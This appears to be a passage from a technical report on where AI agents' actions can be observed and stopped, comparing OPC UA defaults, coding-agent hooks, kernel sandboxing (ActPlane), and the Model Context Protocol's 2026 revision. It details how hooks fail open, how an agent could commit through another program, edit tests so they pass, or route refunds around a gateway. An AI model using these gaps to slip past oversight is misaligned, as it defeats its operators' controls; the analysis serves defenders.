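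Warnings alone did little to stop devices from sharing certificates. Dahlmanns and colleagues found one manufacturer's certificate on 385 devices, so anyone who extracted its secret key from one device could impersonate the others. The manufacturer blamed distributors and operators for not reading the manual, which warned against sharing certificates. It sent security information to all its customers in June 2020. The number of devices sharing a certificate in this way rose from 263 in February to 387 in August.

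### What the labels required

German industry promoted OPC UA as part of Industrie 4.0, a national programme for connecting factories digitally. *What Criteria do Industrie 4.0 Products Need to Fulfil?* (2017), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, set minimum criteria for products labelled "Industrie 4.0". A product had to be reachable over a network with "at least the information model from OPC-UA", the standard's way of organising data.

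ZVEI's security criteria required a threat analysis, documented security capabilities and "appropriately secure identities", but they didn't require the manufacturer to switch on a secure mode. Manufacturers checked their own products, and no outside body had to certify them. The successor published by Germany's economics ministry, Plattform Industrie 4.0's *Which criteria do Industrie 4.0 products need to fulfil?* (2020), kept this approach and called it "deliberately no certification". The label therefore encouraged companies to adopt the interface without giving buyers much assurance about its security settings.

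The OPC Foundation's brochure for Industrie 4.0, *OPC Unified Architecture* (2018), presented the standard as a way for different manufacturers' products to communicate securely. Unlike ZVEI, the Foundation runs a certification scheme. Under its specification of profiles, only products that meet the certification requirements may claim to comply with the standard, while others may say only that they build on it. Test laboratories and an automated tool check each feature in the profiles that a manufacturer has chosen.

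According to the security model, profiles impose requirements on certified products but not on "how the products are used". A certified controller can therefore have strong encryption that its owner never turns on.

### Did later versions change the defaults?

Some of the safer defaults predate the newest scan. Version 1.04, whose security model the OPC Foundation published in August 2018, already required products to have anonymous access off by default and to keep obsolete security policies off until an administrator enabled them. However, the OPC Foundation recommended supporting those policies so that more products could connect.

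In version 1.04, the OPC Foundation wrote that the policy `None` "should" be off if the server had any other policy. In technical standards, "should" normally expresses a recommendation. The current security model, version 1.05.06 from October 2025, uses "shall" instead, which requires `None` to be off by default.

An earlier revision, 1.05.02, required a policy based on elliptic-curve cryptography, which works with short keys, for small, simple products "where security was not required" before. This weakens the argument that small devices must go without protection.

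OPENSCS, a related specification for systems that put serial numbers on packaged products, requires support for role-based permissions, according to the OPC Foundation's *OPENSCS Security Server Facet*. The general server profile in OPC UA version 1.04 had left this support optional.

The scans can't show whether the latest changes work because Bitsight finished collecting its data four months before version 1.05.06 appeared. The devices whose build dates it could read had a median age of about five and a half years, so a better default in a new specification may take years to reach most factories. Administrators can also still override the default. HMS Networks' *Anybus CompactCom 40*, a manual for a communication module, explains how to enable `None` for debugging and warns that one of the settings sends login details unencrypted.

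### From a permission to an enforced rule

If only maintenance engineers may change the bottling plant's fill level, OPC UA provides everything needed to enforce that rule. The request identifies the node, the login identifies the user, and the server can refuse the change before the valves move.

But the owner has to get several settings right together. If anonymous users may write to the fill-level node, the server can't distinguish an engineer from a stranger, so it has to accept or refuse both. If anonymous users may only read the node, the rule can still hold. If the engineer connects with `None`, someone on the network may be able to alter the command after the engineer has logged in. If auditing is off as well, the plant may never find out who made the change.

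PodSecurityPolicy in Kubernetes had a similar weakness. Administrators left this working check off because they couldn't predict what it would break. With OPC UA, anyone who connects to a server can see its security modes, so outsiders can at least detect many of the failures, though they usually can't make the server's owner fix them.

Dahlmanns and colleagues identified and emailed the operators of 50 insecure systems. APNIC's *How secure is your industrial network?* (2020) reports that two operators replied. Four months later, 47 of the systems were still online, and only one had added access control.

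## Where can an AI agent's action be seen and stopped?

In OPC UA, one server receives each request and decides whether to carry it out. An AI agent's action, by contrast, can pass through up to six layers of software, often belonging to different companies, and each layer receives different information about it.

Suppose Anna asks a coding agent to fix a login bug, commit the fix and upload it to her company's code hosting service. The project's instructions include the rule "Run the full test suite before committing". The agent edits a file and runs `npm test`, and the tests pass. It then edits the file again and tries to run `git commit`. The tests ran on an older version of the code, so an enforcement point would have to notice the second edit and stop the commit.

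### One commit through six layers

The model provider's service is the first layer. It receives the conversation so far before each new action, so it could detect the late edit and withhold the commit. Anthropic already runs this kind of check in Claude Code's auto mode, where software decides on many actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A server reviews the commands the model writes. If a company's own code then changes a command, Claude Code can block it because the server reviewed a different version.

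Next, the harness receives the tool call and can hold it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness built around this step, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them. The paper argues that protocols for connecting agents to tools don't settle who authorises an action or how to record the decision. The harness might show Anna a permission prompt with the command `git commit`. She can refuse, but she has to remember for herself whether the last edit came before or after the tests.

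The harness runs shell commands itself, so this commit produces no Model Context Protocol (MCP) message that a gateway could block. If the agent later uploads the code through an MCP tool, a gateway could stop the upload.

The operating system handles a commit no matter which tool started it, because Git has to run as a program and write files. A sandbox could make the project's history read-only, but that would block tested commits as well as untested ones.

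The code-hosting service receives the commit only when the agent uploads it. It has no record of what happened on Anna's laptop, but it can run the tests itself and keep the code out of the shared version if they fail. That works because anyone can test the same code again later. But a service that receives an email can't rerun the agent's earlier work to find out which customer records it read.

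| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it remembers | What can skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's service | the conversation that the harness sends | the model's next reply | whatever the harness sends again | a model on the company's own computers |
| Harness | tool calls, their results and the conversation | a call before it runs | the session, and any records that hooks keep | what a program does after the call has started it |
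| Tool protocol | calls to tools that other programs offer | a call, if the program at either end refuses it | depends on those programs | shell commands and built-in tools |
| Gateway | traffic that passes through it | that traffic | its logs, and history if it uses them | local actions and direct connections |
| Operating-system sandbox | programs, files and network connections | access to any of them | usually only fixed rules | actions on other computers, and sessions with the sandbox off |
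| Receiving service | the request and the account that sent it | changes to its own data | its own records | everything that happens elsewhere |

### Instruction files state rules but enforce none

The rule about tests is in AGENTS.md, a text file of a project's instructions to coding agents. CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's version. The harness adds the text to the prompt, and the model usually follows it, but loading the file doesn't add any check on what the model does next. Claude Code can run a company's code when it loads a CLAUDE.md file. That code is useful for logging but can't block anything.

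Sometimes the instructions don't reach the model. Vaughan (2026), in *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0*, reports that Codex now ignores a project's AGENTS.md if the user hasn't marked the project as trusted. This precaution is sensible because a stranger's project could contain harmful instructions, but it also blocks harmless ones.

In their study of 64 projects' instruction files, Zheng and colleagues sorted the 1,361 rules they found by what a check would need:

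| What a check would need | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of reasoning or style | 17% | explain the reasoning before making a change |
| The contents of files | 38% | prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One system event | 29% | never push directly to the main branch |
| Memory of several events | 16% | run the full test suite before committing |

Ordinary code-checking tools can handle much of the largest group of rules. The rules that need memory are fewer, but 81% of the projects had at least one. They are also the vaguest, and checking 95% of them would require knowledge of the project or the current task that the rule doesn't supply. In Anna's project, for example, somebody has to specify that "the full test suite" means `npm test`.

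### A hook that runs the tests

A hook is a point in the harness where the user's or employer's own code runs. People also use the word for the code itself. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot all have an event called `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model has written a tool call and before the harness runs it. For Anna's commit, the hook would receive roughly this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
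  "cwd": "/home/anna/project",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {"command": "git commit -am 'Fix login'"}
}
```

This description doesn't include the earlier test run or the second edit. The simplest solution is for the hook to run the tests again:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
command=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if [[ "$command" == *"git commit"* ]]; then
    npm test >&2 || exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

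The script extracts the command and runs the tests if the command contains `git commit`. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. All three agents treat exit code 2 from this kind of hook as a refusal. Claude Code also passes the failed test's output to the model, which can then try to fix the code.

This hook searches for the text `git commit`, so if the agent starts another program that makes the commit, the hook misses it. If `jq`, the program that extracts the command, isn't installed, `command` is empty and the script approves everything with exit code 0. The agent can also edit the tests, so a pass doesn't show that they still check anything useful.

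A faster hook could record when the tests last passed and discard the record after any edit. In Claude Code, a hook on the agent's editing tools doesn't run when a shell command rewrites a file, but the `FileChanged` event occurs when any program changes a listed file. `FileChanged` occurs too late to block the edit, but the rule only requires detecting the edit and stopping the commit. In Copilot, the model can send several tool calls at once, and GitHub warns developers not to write hooks that depend on the order of different calls.

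### When the hook itself fails

By default, a hook of this kind can run for ten minutes in Claude Code and Codex, thirty seconds in Copilot, and five seconds in xAI's Grok Build. A test suite that takes fifteen minutes would exceed all of these limits. Developers can set a longer limit, but they have to know that they need one.

If the hook times out in Claude Code, the commit continues to the normal permission check. Developers can change this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. Copilot always lets the call continue after a timeout, even if an administrator installed the hook as company policy. GitHub chose this so that a slow hook wouldn't silently block people's work.

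Coding agents respond differently when a hook fails. Claude Code normally lets the action through if the hook crashes or its file path is mistyped. Copilot refuses the tool call if a hook running as a local command crashes, but allows it if the hook is on a web server that can't be reached. Copilot also refuses the call if a hook that runs before it returns exit code 1, which many programs use to report an error. Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, let the action continue by default when a hook returns that code.

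Cursor had a related problem. A user reported in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook* that the agent ran a command when the hook's refusal contained a formatting error. Cursor agreed that letting the command run was "the wrong default" for security hooks. Kubernetes admission webhooks fail closed by default, even though that can stop a whole cluster. Failing closed on a laptop would stop only one person's agent, so coding agents arguably have less reason to let actions through when a hook breaks.

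### Does a hook written for one agent work in another?

Other companies have begun to adopt Claude Code's format. Copilot reads hooks from Claude Code's settings files in a project and translates the names of tools. Grok Build does the same, and also reads Cursor's files. Hugging Face's *Hook Events and the Agent Lifecycle* notes that Codex's events are deliberately close to Claude Code's, which makes scripts easier to share. The format is therefore becoming a de facto standard, although the agents still respond differently to the same hook:

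| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | more than 30 | 12 | 14 |
| Tool calls that hooks can check | nearly all | simple shell commands, file edits and MCP calls | all |
| Answers before a tool call | allow, deny, ask the user, or defer | deny, or allow with changes | allow, deny, or ask the user |

The count for Codex comes from Vaughan, and the other details come from OpenAI's *Hooks*. *Hooks* calls the check before a tool call "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

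The same hook can have different effects in different agents. Suppose Anna's company writes a hook that returns "ask" before every commit. Claude Code normally shows a permission prompt. Copilot's cloud version has no user to ask, so it refuses the commit. Codex doesn't yet support "ask", so it reports an error and goes ahead with the commit.

Claude Code and Codex both have an event called `PostToolUse`, but Claude Code triggers it only after a tool succeeds, while Codex also triggers it after a shell command that ends with an error. If a company uses this event in Claude Code to record successful tests and copies the hook to Codex without adding a check of the result, the hook will record failed tests as passed.

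Mistral AI's agent, Vibe, uses different field names from Claude Code. Mistral AI's documentation says that Vibe has a field called `decision`, which defaults to "allow", and that it accepts unrecognized fields. Claude Code expects a refusal in a field called `permissionDecision`, inside another object. If a developer reused a Claude Code refusal in Vibe, Vibe would find no `decision` field and allow the call.

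serpro69's *0005 codex hook enforcement gap* describes a project that used hooks in Claude Code to keep the agent away from certain files. In Codex, hooks didn't cover the tool that reads files, so the project couldn't use them to enforce the same rule, and the developer accepted the gap.

### Settings that an employer controls

A developer can usually remove a hook from their own settings, so companies need hooks that developers can't remove. All three agents offer them. Claude Code and Codex can be set to run only hooks that administrators have approved. In Copilot's command-line version, administrators can install policy hooks that ordinary users can't edit or turn off.

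OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how administrators can also control permissions. They can prevent users from turning off the sandbox or approval prompts, and limit which MCP servers Codex may use. One sample rule makes Codex ask the user before any `git commit` or `git push`. These central rules can forbid a command or require a prompt before it runs, but they can't approve it, so an administrator can't accidentally loosen a stricter rule elsewhere. When the prompt appears, Anna still has to work out whether the tests are up to date.

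Codex can download these requirements from OpenAI's servers. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without them. Administrators who don't want to depend on the download can install a requirements file on each computer.

Hooks can be dangerous too, because they are programs that run on the user's computer. Codex won't run a new or edited hook until the user has reviewed it, unless an administrator manages the hook. This protects Anna from a malicious hook in a project she has downloaded, but if a colleague improves the hook that runs the tests, the hook won't run until she approves the new version.

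The test rule creates a different problem for Copilot's policy hooks, which run outside the sandbox. GitHub warns against using them to run scripts from the project. The hook that runs `npm test` does this, and the agent may have just edited the code that the hook runs. A company could avoid this by running the tests on the code-hosting service instead.

The cloud version of Copilot doesn't support policy hooks. It reads hooks from the project, so people who can change the project can change the checks. Users also don't get permission prompts, because the agent has permission to use all its tools from the start. GitHub relies instead on a temporary sandbox with a firewall that by default allows connections only to GitHub and Copilot addresses. When the job ends, the sandbox disappears along with any log that a hook saved there. A company that wants to reconstruct the agent's actions later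 has to send the log elsewhere during the job, and may need to open the firewall to do so.

### Moving the check into the operating system

A sandbox can close some of the gaps that hooks leave. Codex administrators can list files that the agent isn't allowed to read, and the sandbox applies the list to both the agent's file tools and the programs it starts. This would let serpro69's project enforce the rule it couldn't enforce with hooks, although on Windows the list covers only the file tools.

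Network limits also have gaps. Codex can restrict programs to approved domain names, but it has to look up which computer each name refers to, and an attacker may be able to change the answer afterwards. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends that companies facing this threat add another control at a lower layer.

Ordinary sandboxes have fixed rules and no memory of earlier events. ActPlane adds memory in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Adapted to Anna's project, its rule about tests would look roughly like this:

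```
rule tests-before-commit:
    kill exec "git" "commit"
    unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
    since write "**/*.js"
```

ActPlane stops the commit unless `npm test` has succeeded since the last change to a JavaScript file. Anna's second edit came after the tests passed, so she would have to run them again. However, the rule identifies Git by name, so a different program could make the same commit without triggering it.

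Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they had an AI agent write three scenarios that broke it and two that followed it, for 190 in total. In one of the three violations, the agent directly requested the forbidden action. In the other two, the action happened inside a program the agent had started. After each scenario, the tested agent could take up to five more steps. An outcome counted as correct if the agent corrected a violation or if the system left permitted work alone.

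| System | Where it checks | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judges each call | tool call | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching, as in many hooks | tool call | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between calls | tool call | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | kernel | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | kernel | 75.8% |

A system that did nothing would have scored about 40% by leaving the permitted work alone, so the tool-level checks added little. But all the systems did about equally well on direct violations, so the size of ActPlane's lead depends on the team's choice to put two-thirds of the violations inside other programs. The test didn't measure how often agents break rules that way in everyday work.

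ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted scenarios, almost always because a language model had translated the rule too broadly. Missed violations were easier to fix. Detection rose from 77% to 95% after the team showed the model what it had missed and let it revise the rules once.

Without explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations as it did with them, but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when an explanation identified the broken rule. An agent that receives only "permission denied" can't tell whether it should run the tests, ask Anna or try another command. Hooks can also explain why they blocked an action, so this advantage doesn't depend on working in the kernel.

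With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a large software build by 6.5% and an agent's work by about 2%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. The team took these measurements when no rule was being broken.

### What the operating system cannot tell

When a program opens a file, the operating system receives the file's path and can identify the program. If an agent opens a customer's record, this information is the same whether the agent is answering the customer's complaint or building a marketing list. The harness has the conversation and can at least estimate the purpose, but it may miss a file that another program opens. A company that wants to know both which files are opened and why would have to combine information from the operating system and the harness.

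ActPlane's results on 361 workplace tasks, all of which asked the agent to do something unsafe, show other things that can't be judged from the kernel. Without protection, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these, and also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In some of the 28 cases it missed, the harm was in the wording of a message or the contents of a file. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service by a route that ActPlane didn't check.

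ActPlane also needs somebody to translate a project's rules into specific commands and files. Zheng and colleagues give much of this work to the agent, because it has already read the project and knows that `npm test` runs the tests. An agent can't weaken rules loaded before it started. But the team doesn't treat rules the agent writes for itself as a security guarantee, since an attacker who controls the agent could make it write useless ones.

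## What can the Model Context Protocol enforce, and what does it leave to others?

The operating system on Anna's laptop can stop a program running there, but it can't enforce a refund limit on another company's payment server. Agents often request actions such as refunds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Because every MCP tool call has the same format, a gateway can find the tool's name and arguments without knowing how the tool works. MCP's rules on who may call a tool and whether a person must approve the call are much looser than its rules on format.

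### Host, client and server

Suppose a shop's support agent uses three MCP servers, one for payments, one for customer records and one for email. The application that runs the agent, usually the harness, is called the host. For each server, the host creates a separate client, which is the part of the host that exchanges messages with that server. Here the host has three clients.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policies, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers should receive only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see what the agent does on other servers.

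The email provider doesn't learn what the agent read in the customer database, which is good for privacy. But this also means the email server can't enforce the rule "send no outside email after reading a customer record". The host can, and so can a gateway that handles the traffic to both servers.

A server can run on the same computer as the host or somewhere on the internet. The host usually exchanges messages with a local server through its standard input and output (stdio), and with a remote server through HTTP, the protocol of the web. Some of MCP's rules apply only to HTTP.

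### One tool call

The agent wants to refund $450. Its client has already requested the payment server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The client now sends this request, adapted from an example in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026):

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
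Authorization: Bearer (access token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund",
    "arguments": {"order": "12345", "amount": 450},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        {"name": "SupportAgent", "version": "1.0"},
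      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, and everything below it is the body. The `Authorization` line appears only if the server uses access tokens. The server either carries out the refund and returns the result, or returns an error that the model can read.

The request identifies the software that sent it, but only by a self-reported name. The token may identify the user. No standard field records whether a person approved the refund. If the shop requires a supervisor to approve every refund, the payment server can't distinguish an approved call from one that the harness sent automatically.

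### What changed in July 2026

The maintainers released this version of MCP on 28 July 2026, and it was still the latest in mid-November. Their announcement reported close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One company's automated builds can download the same kit many times a day, so this figure is not a count of users.

The main purpose of the release was to let any copy of a server handle any request, which makes large services easier to run. Several of the changes also affect oversight.

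Under the previous version, a server could assign a session identifier, which the client repeated in a header on every call. A gateway could use it to group the calls. The new version has no sessions, and a server must not assume that two requests belong together just because they arrived over the same connection. If a server needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes this in later calls as an ordinary argument. A gateway can't recognise such an argument without information about the particular tool.

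Losing sessions matters less than it might seem, because each session connected one client to one server and so never linked a read on the customer-records server to a message on the email server.

If the payment server accepted any valid basket identifier, no matter who sent it, one customer's agent could open another customer's basket. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the basket. According to SecurityWeek, the internet company Akamai found that the revision removes several kinds of vulnerability but, in some new areas, makes security depend heavily on the quality of each implementation.

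The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers are also new. Previously, a gateway had to read the whole request body to learn which tool an agent was calling. The fix came 16 months after MCP adopted this form of HTTP transport in March 2025.

The maintainers also fixed the names of the fields for trace identifiers, which engineers use to follow one operation through several programs. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists three fields, of which `traceparent` is the most useful here. If the host uses the same trace for the customer lookup and the email, an investigator can later connect the two in the logs. But hosts don't have to send a trace identifier, and if a host starts a new trace for every call, the investigator can't connect the log entries this way.

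A server may now ask the user a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", only while handling a client's request. The server answers a tool call with its question, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Every question therefore arises from an action that the user or the agent started. The database company Supabase plans to use this to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

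The Model Context Protocol lets a server require approval before it acts, but the reply comes through the client. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) allows the client to gather that reply "from the user or other sources", so the server has to trust that a person answered. The server should also check that the repeated call is the one the user approved. To do this, it can send a sealed note with its question, and the client returns the note unchanged. The specification recommends that the note contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request. This resembles the single-action permits that Wu and colleagues designed, but the note can be reused unless the server prevents it.

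The maintainers deprecated MCP's logging feature, which servers used to send log messages to clients. It will keep working for at least twelve months. They recommend replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring data, or, for local servers, the program's standard error output.

The old logging feature carried only the messages that a server's developer had chosen to write, so it was never an audit trail. Under the new version, a server may send those messages only if the client asks for them. With or without this feature, an organisation that wants to reconstruct an agent's actions has to collect records from the host, the gateway and the servers.

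### What a gateway can decide

A gateway in front of the shop's three servers could enforce some rules from the headers alone. Others depend on the arguments or on earlier calls:

| Rule | What the gateway needs | Where it can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may never issue refunds | tool name | header |
| Only the support team may issue refunds | tool name and user | headers, if the gateway can read the token |
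| No refund above $500 | amount | body, or a header if the payment server's developer arranged this |
| No email to outsiders | all recipients | body |
| No email to outsiders after reading a customer record | recipients and earlier reads | body, and records that the gateway or host keeps |
| No refund without a supervisor's approval | the approval | a separate system, because the call has no field for it |

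A server's developer can require clients to copy an argument into a header by marking it. If the payment server's developer marks the amount, the request gets another header, `Mcp-Param-Amount: 450`, and the gateway can enforce the $500 limit without reading the body. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, calls this the "underrated part" of the new headers.

Developers can copy only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values into headers. They can't copy a refund of $449.99 unless they record it in cents, or an email's recipients if the tool takes them as a list. They also shouldn't copy personal data, because every server along the route can read the headers. Much of the information a privacy rule would need is therefore excluded.

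Whoever wrote the server decides which arguments appear in the headers, not the gateway's owner. If the payment company doesn't mark the amount, the shop has to use a gateway that reads the body. Many gateways do, including several that pass arguments to Open Policy Agent or Cedar.

A decision based on headers is reliable only if the headers match the body. A client could write `get_order` in the header and `refund` in the body. Servers that process the body must reject such a request, but only from the July version onward. The specification therefore recommends that a gateway enforcing rules from these headers refuse requests that use an older version. The gateway can't assume that the server will refuse them. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, a beta of the official TypeScript kit accepts requests in the 2025 format by default, at the same address as new ones.

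Local servers that communicate through stdio send no HTTP headers, and their traffic normally never reaches a network gateway.

The gateway has to work out which calls belong to the same task before it can apply the rule that blocks email after an agent reads a customer record. It could group calls by user, but then if an employee runs two agents, one agent's read might block the other's email. It could use trace identifiers if the host sends them consistently. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post about the hints that servers attach to their tools that users combine tools from several servers, and concluded that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Four months later, the maintainers removed the protocol's only session identifier, so hosts and gateways now have to define a session for themselves.

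Gateways also differ in how they handle errors. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a published design, requires every component to refuse the action if an error occurs, whereas many of the coding-agent hooks described earlier let the action proceed. Microsoft's design also compares each tool's definition with an earlier copy, which can reveal whether a server has changed the tool since someone approved it.

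### Mandatory, recommended and optional

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification, begins its requirements with "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations." Publications nonetheless disagree about whether MCP requires authorisation.

The rest of that document contains many requirements marked "MUST", which may explain the confusion. They apply to implementations that adopt its authorisation system, which is based on OAuth. OAuth is a common standard for giving an application a token that lets it act for a user without knowing the user's password. An HTTP server that supports authorisation "should" use this system, so it may use another if there is a good reason. A local stdio server should not use it, and should take its credentials from the environment it runs in.

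| Subject | What the specification asks for | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Support authorisation at all | optional |
| | Use MCP's OAuth rules, if an HTTP server supports authorisation | recommended |
| | Accept only tokens issued for this server, under those rules | mandatory |
| | Authenticate all HTTP connections | recommended |
| Access | Put "proper access controls" on a server's tools | mandatory |
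| User consent | Let a person refuse tool calls | recommended |
| | Ask the user before sensitive operations | recommended |
| Tool descriptions | Treat a tool's hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted | mandatory |
| Records | Log tool use for audits | recommended for clients |

A draft on the website of the IETF, the main internet standards body, makes the opposite mistake when it states that MCP "does not include normative security requirements". The mandatory rows show that it includes some, but a server that lets anyone in can still meet them. The specification requires servers to have proper access controls but doesn't define "proper", and allowing everyone may be reasonable for a weather service.

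A host can run every tool without asking the user and still follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. A July 2026 draft of the protocol's overview says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But the same page says that words such as "must" are binding only in capitals, so the lower-case "must" here isn't binding, and the detailed rules on tools use "SHOULD". The page also says that MCP can't enforce principles like this one at the protocol level.

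A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and some gateways pass these labels to a policy engine. The labels are only hints, so a policy that allows every tool labelled read-only depends on the server's developer having labelled the tools correctly. Limiting what the server can do is safer. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a system at GitHub in which the MCP server has read-only access and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes. In that system, a wrong label wouldn't give the agent permission to write.

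A server that uses MCP's authorisation can enforce quite detailed rules. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If a token lacks the scope for an action, the server can refuse the call and tell the client which scope it needs. The required scope may depend on the call's arguments, so the payment server could require an extra scope for refunds over $500. The client can then send the user to approve it. But unless the server adds another check, the client can normally keep making large refunds with the new token until the token expires.

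An MCP server may accept only tokens issued for it. When a gateway acts as the agent's MCP server, the token it receives is meant for the gateway, so it can't pass that token on to the payment server and needs a second one. How the gateway gets the second token determines whether the payment server can still identify the employee behind the call.

### Letting the employer decide who connects

In MCP's ordinary authorisation process, each employee connects each server and approves access in a browser. With 40 employees and ten servers, this could mean 400 approvals, any of which might be for a server the company never intended to use.

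The enterprise-managed authorisation extension moves this decision to an administrator. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the login company Okta were adopting it. It relies on the company's identity provider, the service through which employees already log in:

1. An administrator decides which employees may use which MCP servers.
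2. An employee logs in to the host through the identity provider.
3. The client asks the identity provider for access to a particular server. If the administrator's policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed grant.
4. The client exchanges the grant for an access token from the authorisation server that protects the MCP server.
5. The client sends this token with each tool call.

Employees no longer have to approve each connection. In Anthropic's version, which its *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes as the first, employees get access through their existing groups and roles. The server's owner also keeps some control. Atlassian, which was testing the extension in a private beta, still checks the company's grant and then issues its own tokens with limited scopes.

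The extension can enforce a rule such as "only the finance team may connect to the payment server", and it can limit which scopes each team gets. But the identity provider makes its decision when the client requests access and doesn't receive the later tool calls, so it can't limit a refund to $500 or stop an email because the agent has just read a customer record. The host, the gateway or the server still has to make those checks.

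The extension also works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation system all support it. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to find incompatibilities between them. The extension doesn't remove other ways to connect. If a server also accepts ordinary logins, an employee might reach it from a host that the company doesn't manage, so the company would have to block that route separately.

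The change has a drawback for users. Each employee used to see an approval screen before an agent got access to their account, even if many clicked through it without reading. Under the extension, they no longer see that screen because an administrator has agreed on their behalf.

### How many servers check who is calling?

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so only measurements can show how common it is. A May 2026 study of 7,973 live remote servers found that 40.55% had no authentication. An August 2026 audit of 414 servers found that 380, nearly 92%, had no OAuth.

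Both figures can be correct because the May figure counts servers without any authentication, while the August figure counts servers without OAuth, which is only one form of authentication. A server that requires a secret key from every caller counts as authenticated in the May study but belongs among the servers without OAuth in the August audit. For example, both results would be correct for the same set of servers if 41% had no authentication, 51% used keys or something similar, and 8% used OAuth.

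Differences between the samples may also explain part of the gap. The May study counted servers that were running and reachable over the internet. An audit that includes programs meant to run locally would find less OAuth, because under MCP's rules stdio servers should not use its OAuth system. The August figure therefore does not show that 92% of servers are open to anyone, and comparing the two dates does not show that security got worse over the summer.

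A server that only reports the weather can reasonably go without authentication, but the same setting would be a serious problem on a server that issues refunds. The 40.55% figure combines both kinds, so it measures the share of servers that let strangers in, but not how much harm a stranger could do.

Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure either. The May researchers tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. That is strong evidence that developers find these rules hard to implement correctly. It doesn't mean that an outsider could get into all 119, because the count doesn't distinguish minor omissions from flaws that would allow access. The tests also predate the July revision, which tightened several authorisation rules, so they can't show whether the new version helps.

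A study from September 2026 suggests that where a server runs may affect whether it requires authentication. On one hosting platform, 53 of 56 servers (95%) required it, compared with 10 of 20 (50%) elsewhere. The second group is so small that, even if it were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27% and 73%. Still, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size.

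An obvious explanation is that the platform makes authentication the default, or at least easy to switch on. This would fit with OPC UA, where many owners left optional security off. A developer may never get around to building a login system for a small tool, but would have to make an effort to remove one that the platform provides.

But the developers chose their platforms, and that choice could produce the same result. A platform that sells to businesses will attract more servers that hold private data, and their owners would probably require authentication on any platform. One company might also have published several of the 56 servers from the same template, in which case they shouldn't count as separate decisions. The study supports the idea that defaults matter, but it can't separate their effect from the effect of which customers each platform attracts. A better test would compare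 new servers on one platform before and after it changed its default.

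## Will agents keep acting through tool protocols?

MCP will probably last as a way for agents to reach other companies' services, but agents already do much of their work by other routes. Even if a shop puts a gateway in front of its MCP servers, its support agent could bypass it and issue refunds by running the payment company's command-line program, sending a web request directly, or clicking through the payment website.

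### One refund, five routes

Here is a $450 refund by each route, slightly simplified. An API is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.

```
direct API call   POST api.pay.example/refunds {"order": "12345", "amount": 450}
command line      pay refund 12345 --amount 450
MCP               tools/call refund {"order": "12345", "amount": 450}
code              for order in late_orders: refund(order.id, order.total)
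screen            click(x=812, y=440)
```

In the first three cases, the harness can read the order and the amount before anything happens. Neither appears in the code, because the program looks them up as it runs. The click is only a position, so a check would also need the screenshot to determine that the button there is labeled "Refund".

| Route | What the harness can check | Where else someone can check the refund |
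|---|---|---|
| Direct API call | the request, unless a script builds it | the service, or a company proxy that can decrypt the traffic |
| Command-line program | the command | the operating system, which receives the program's arguments, and the service |
| MCP | tool name and arguments | a gateway, the MCP server and the service |
| Code that calls tools | the program, before it looks up the amounts | a gateway, if each call reaches it separately, and the service |
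| Screen | a position and a screenshot | the service, which receives what a person's browser would send |

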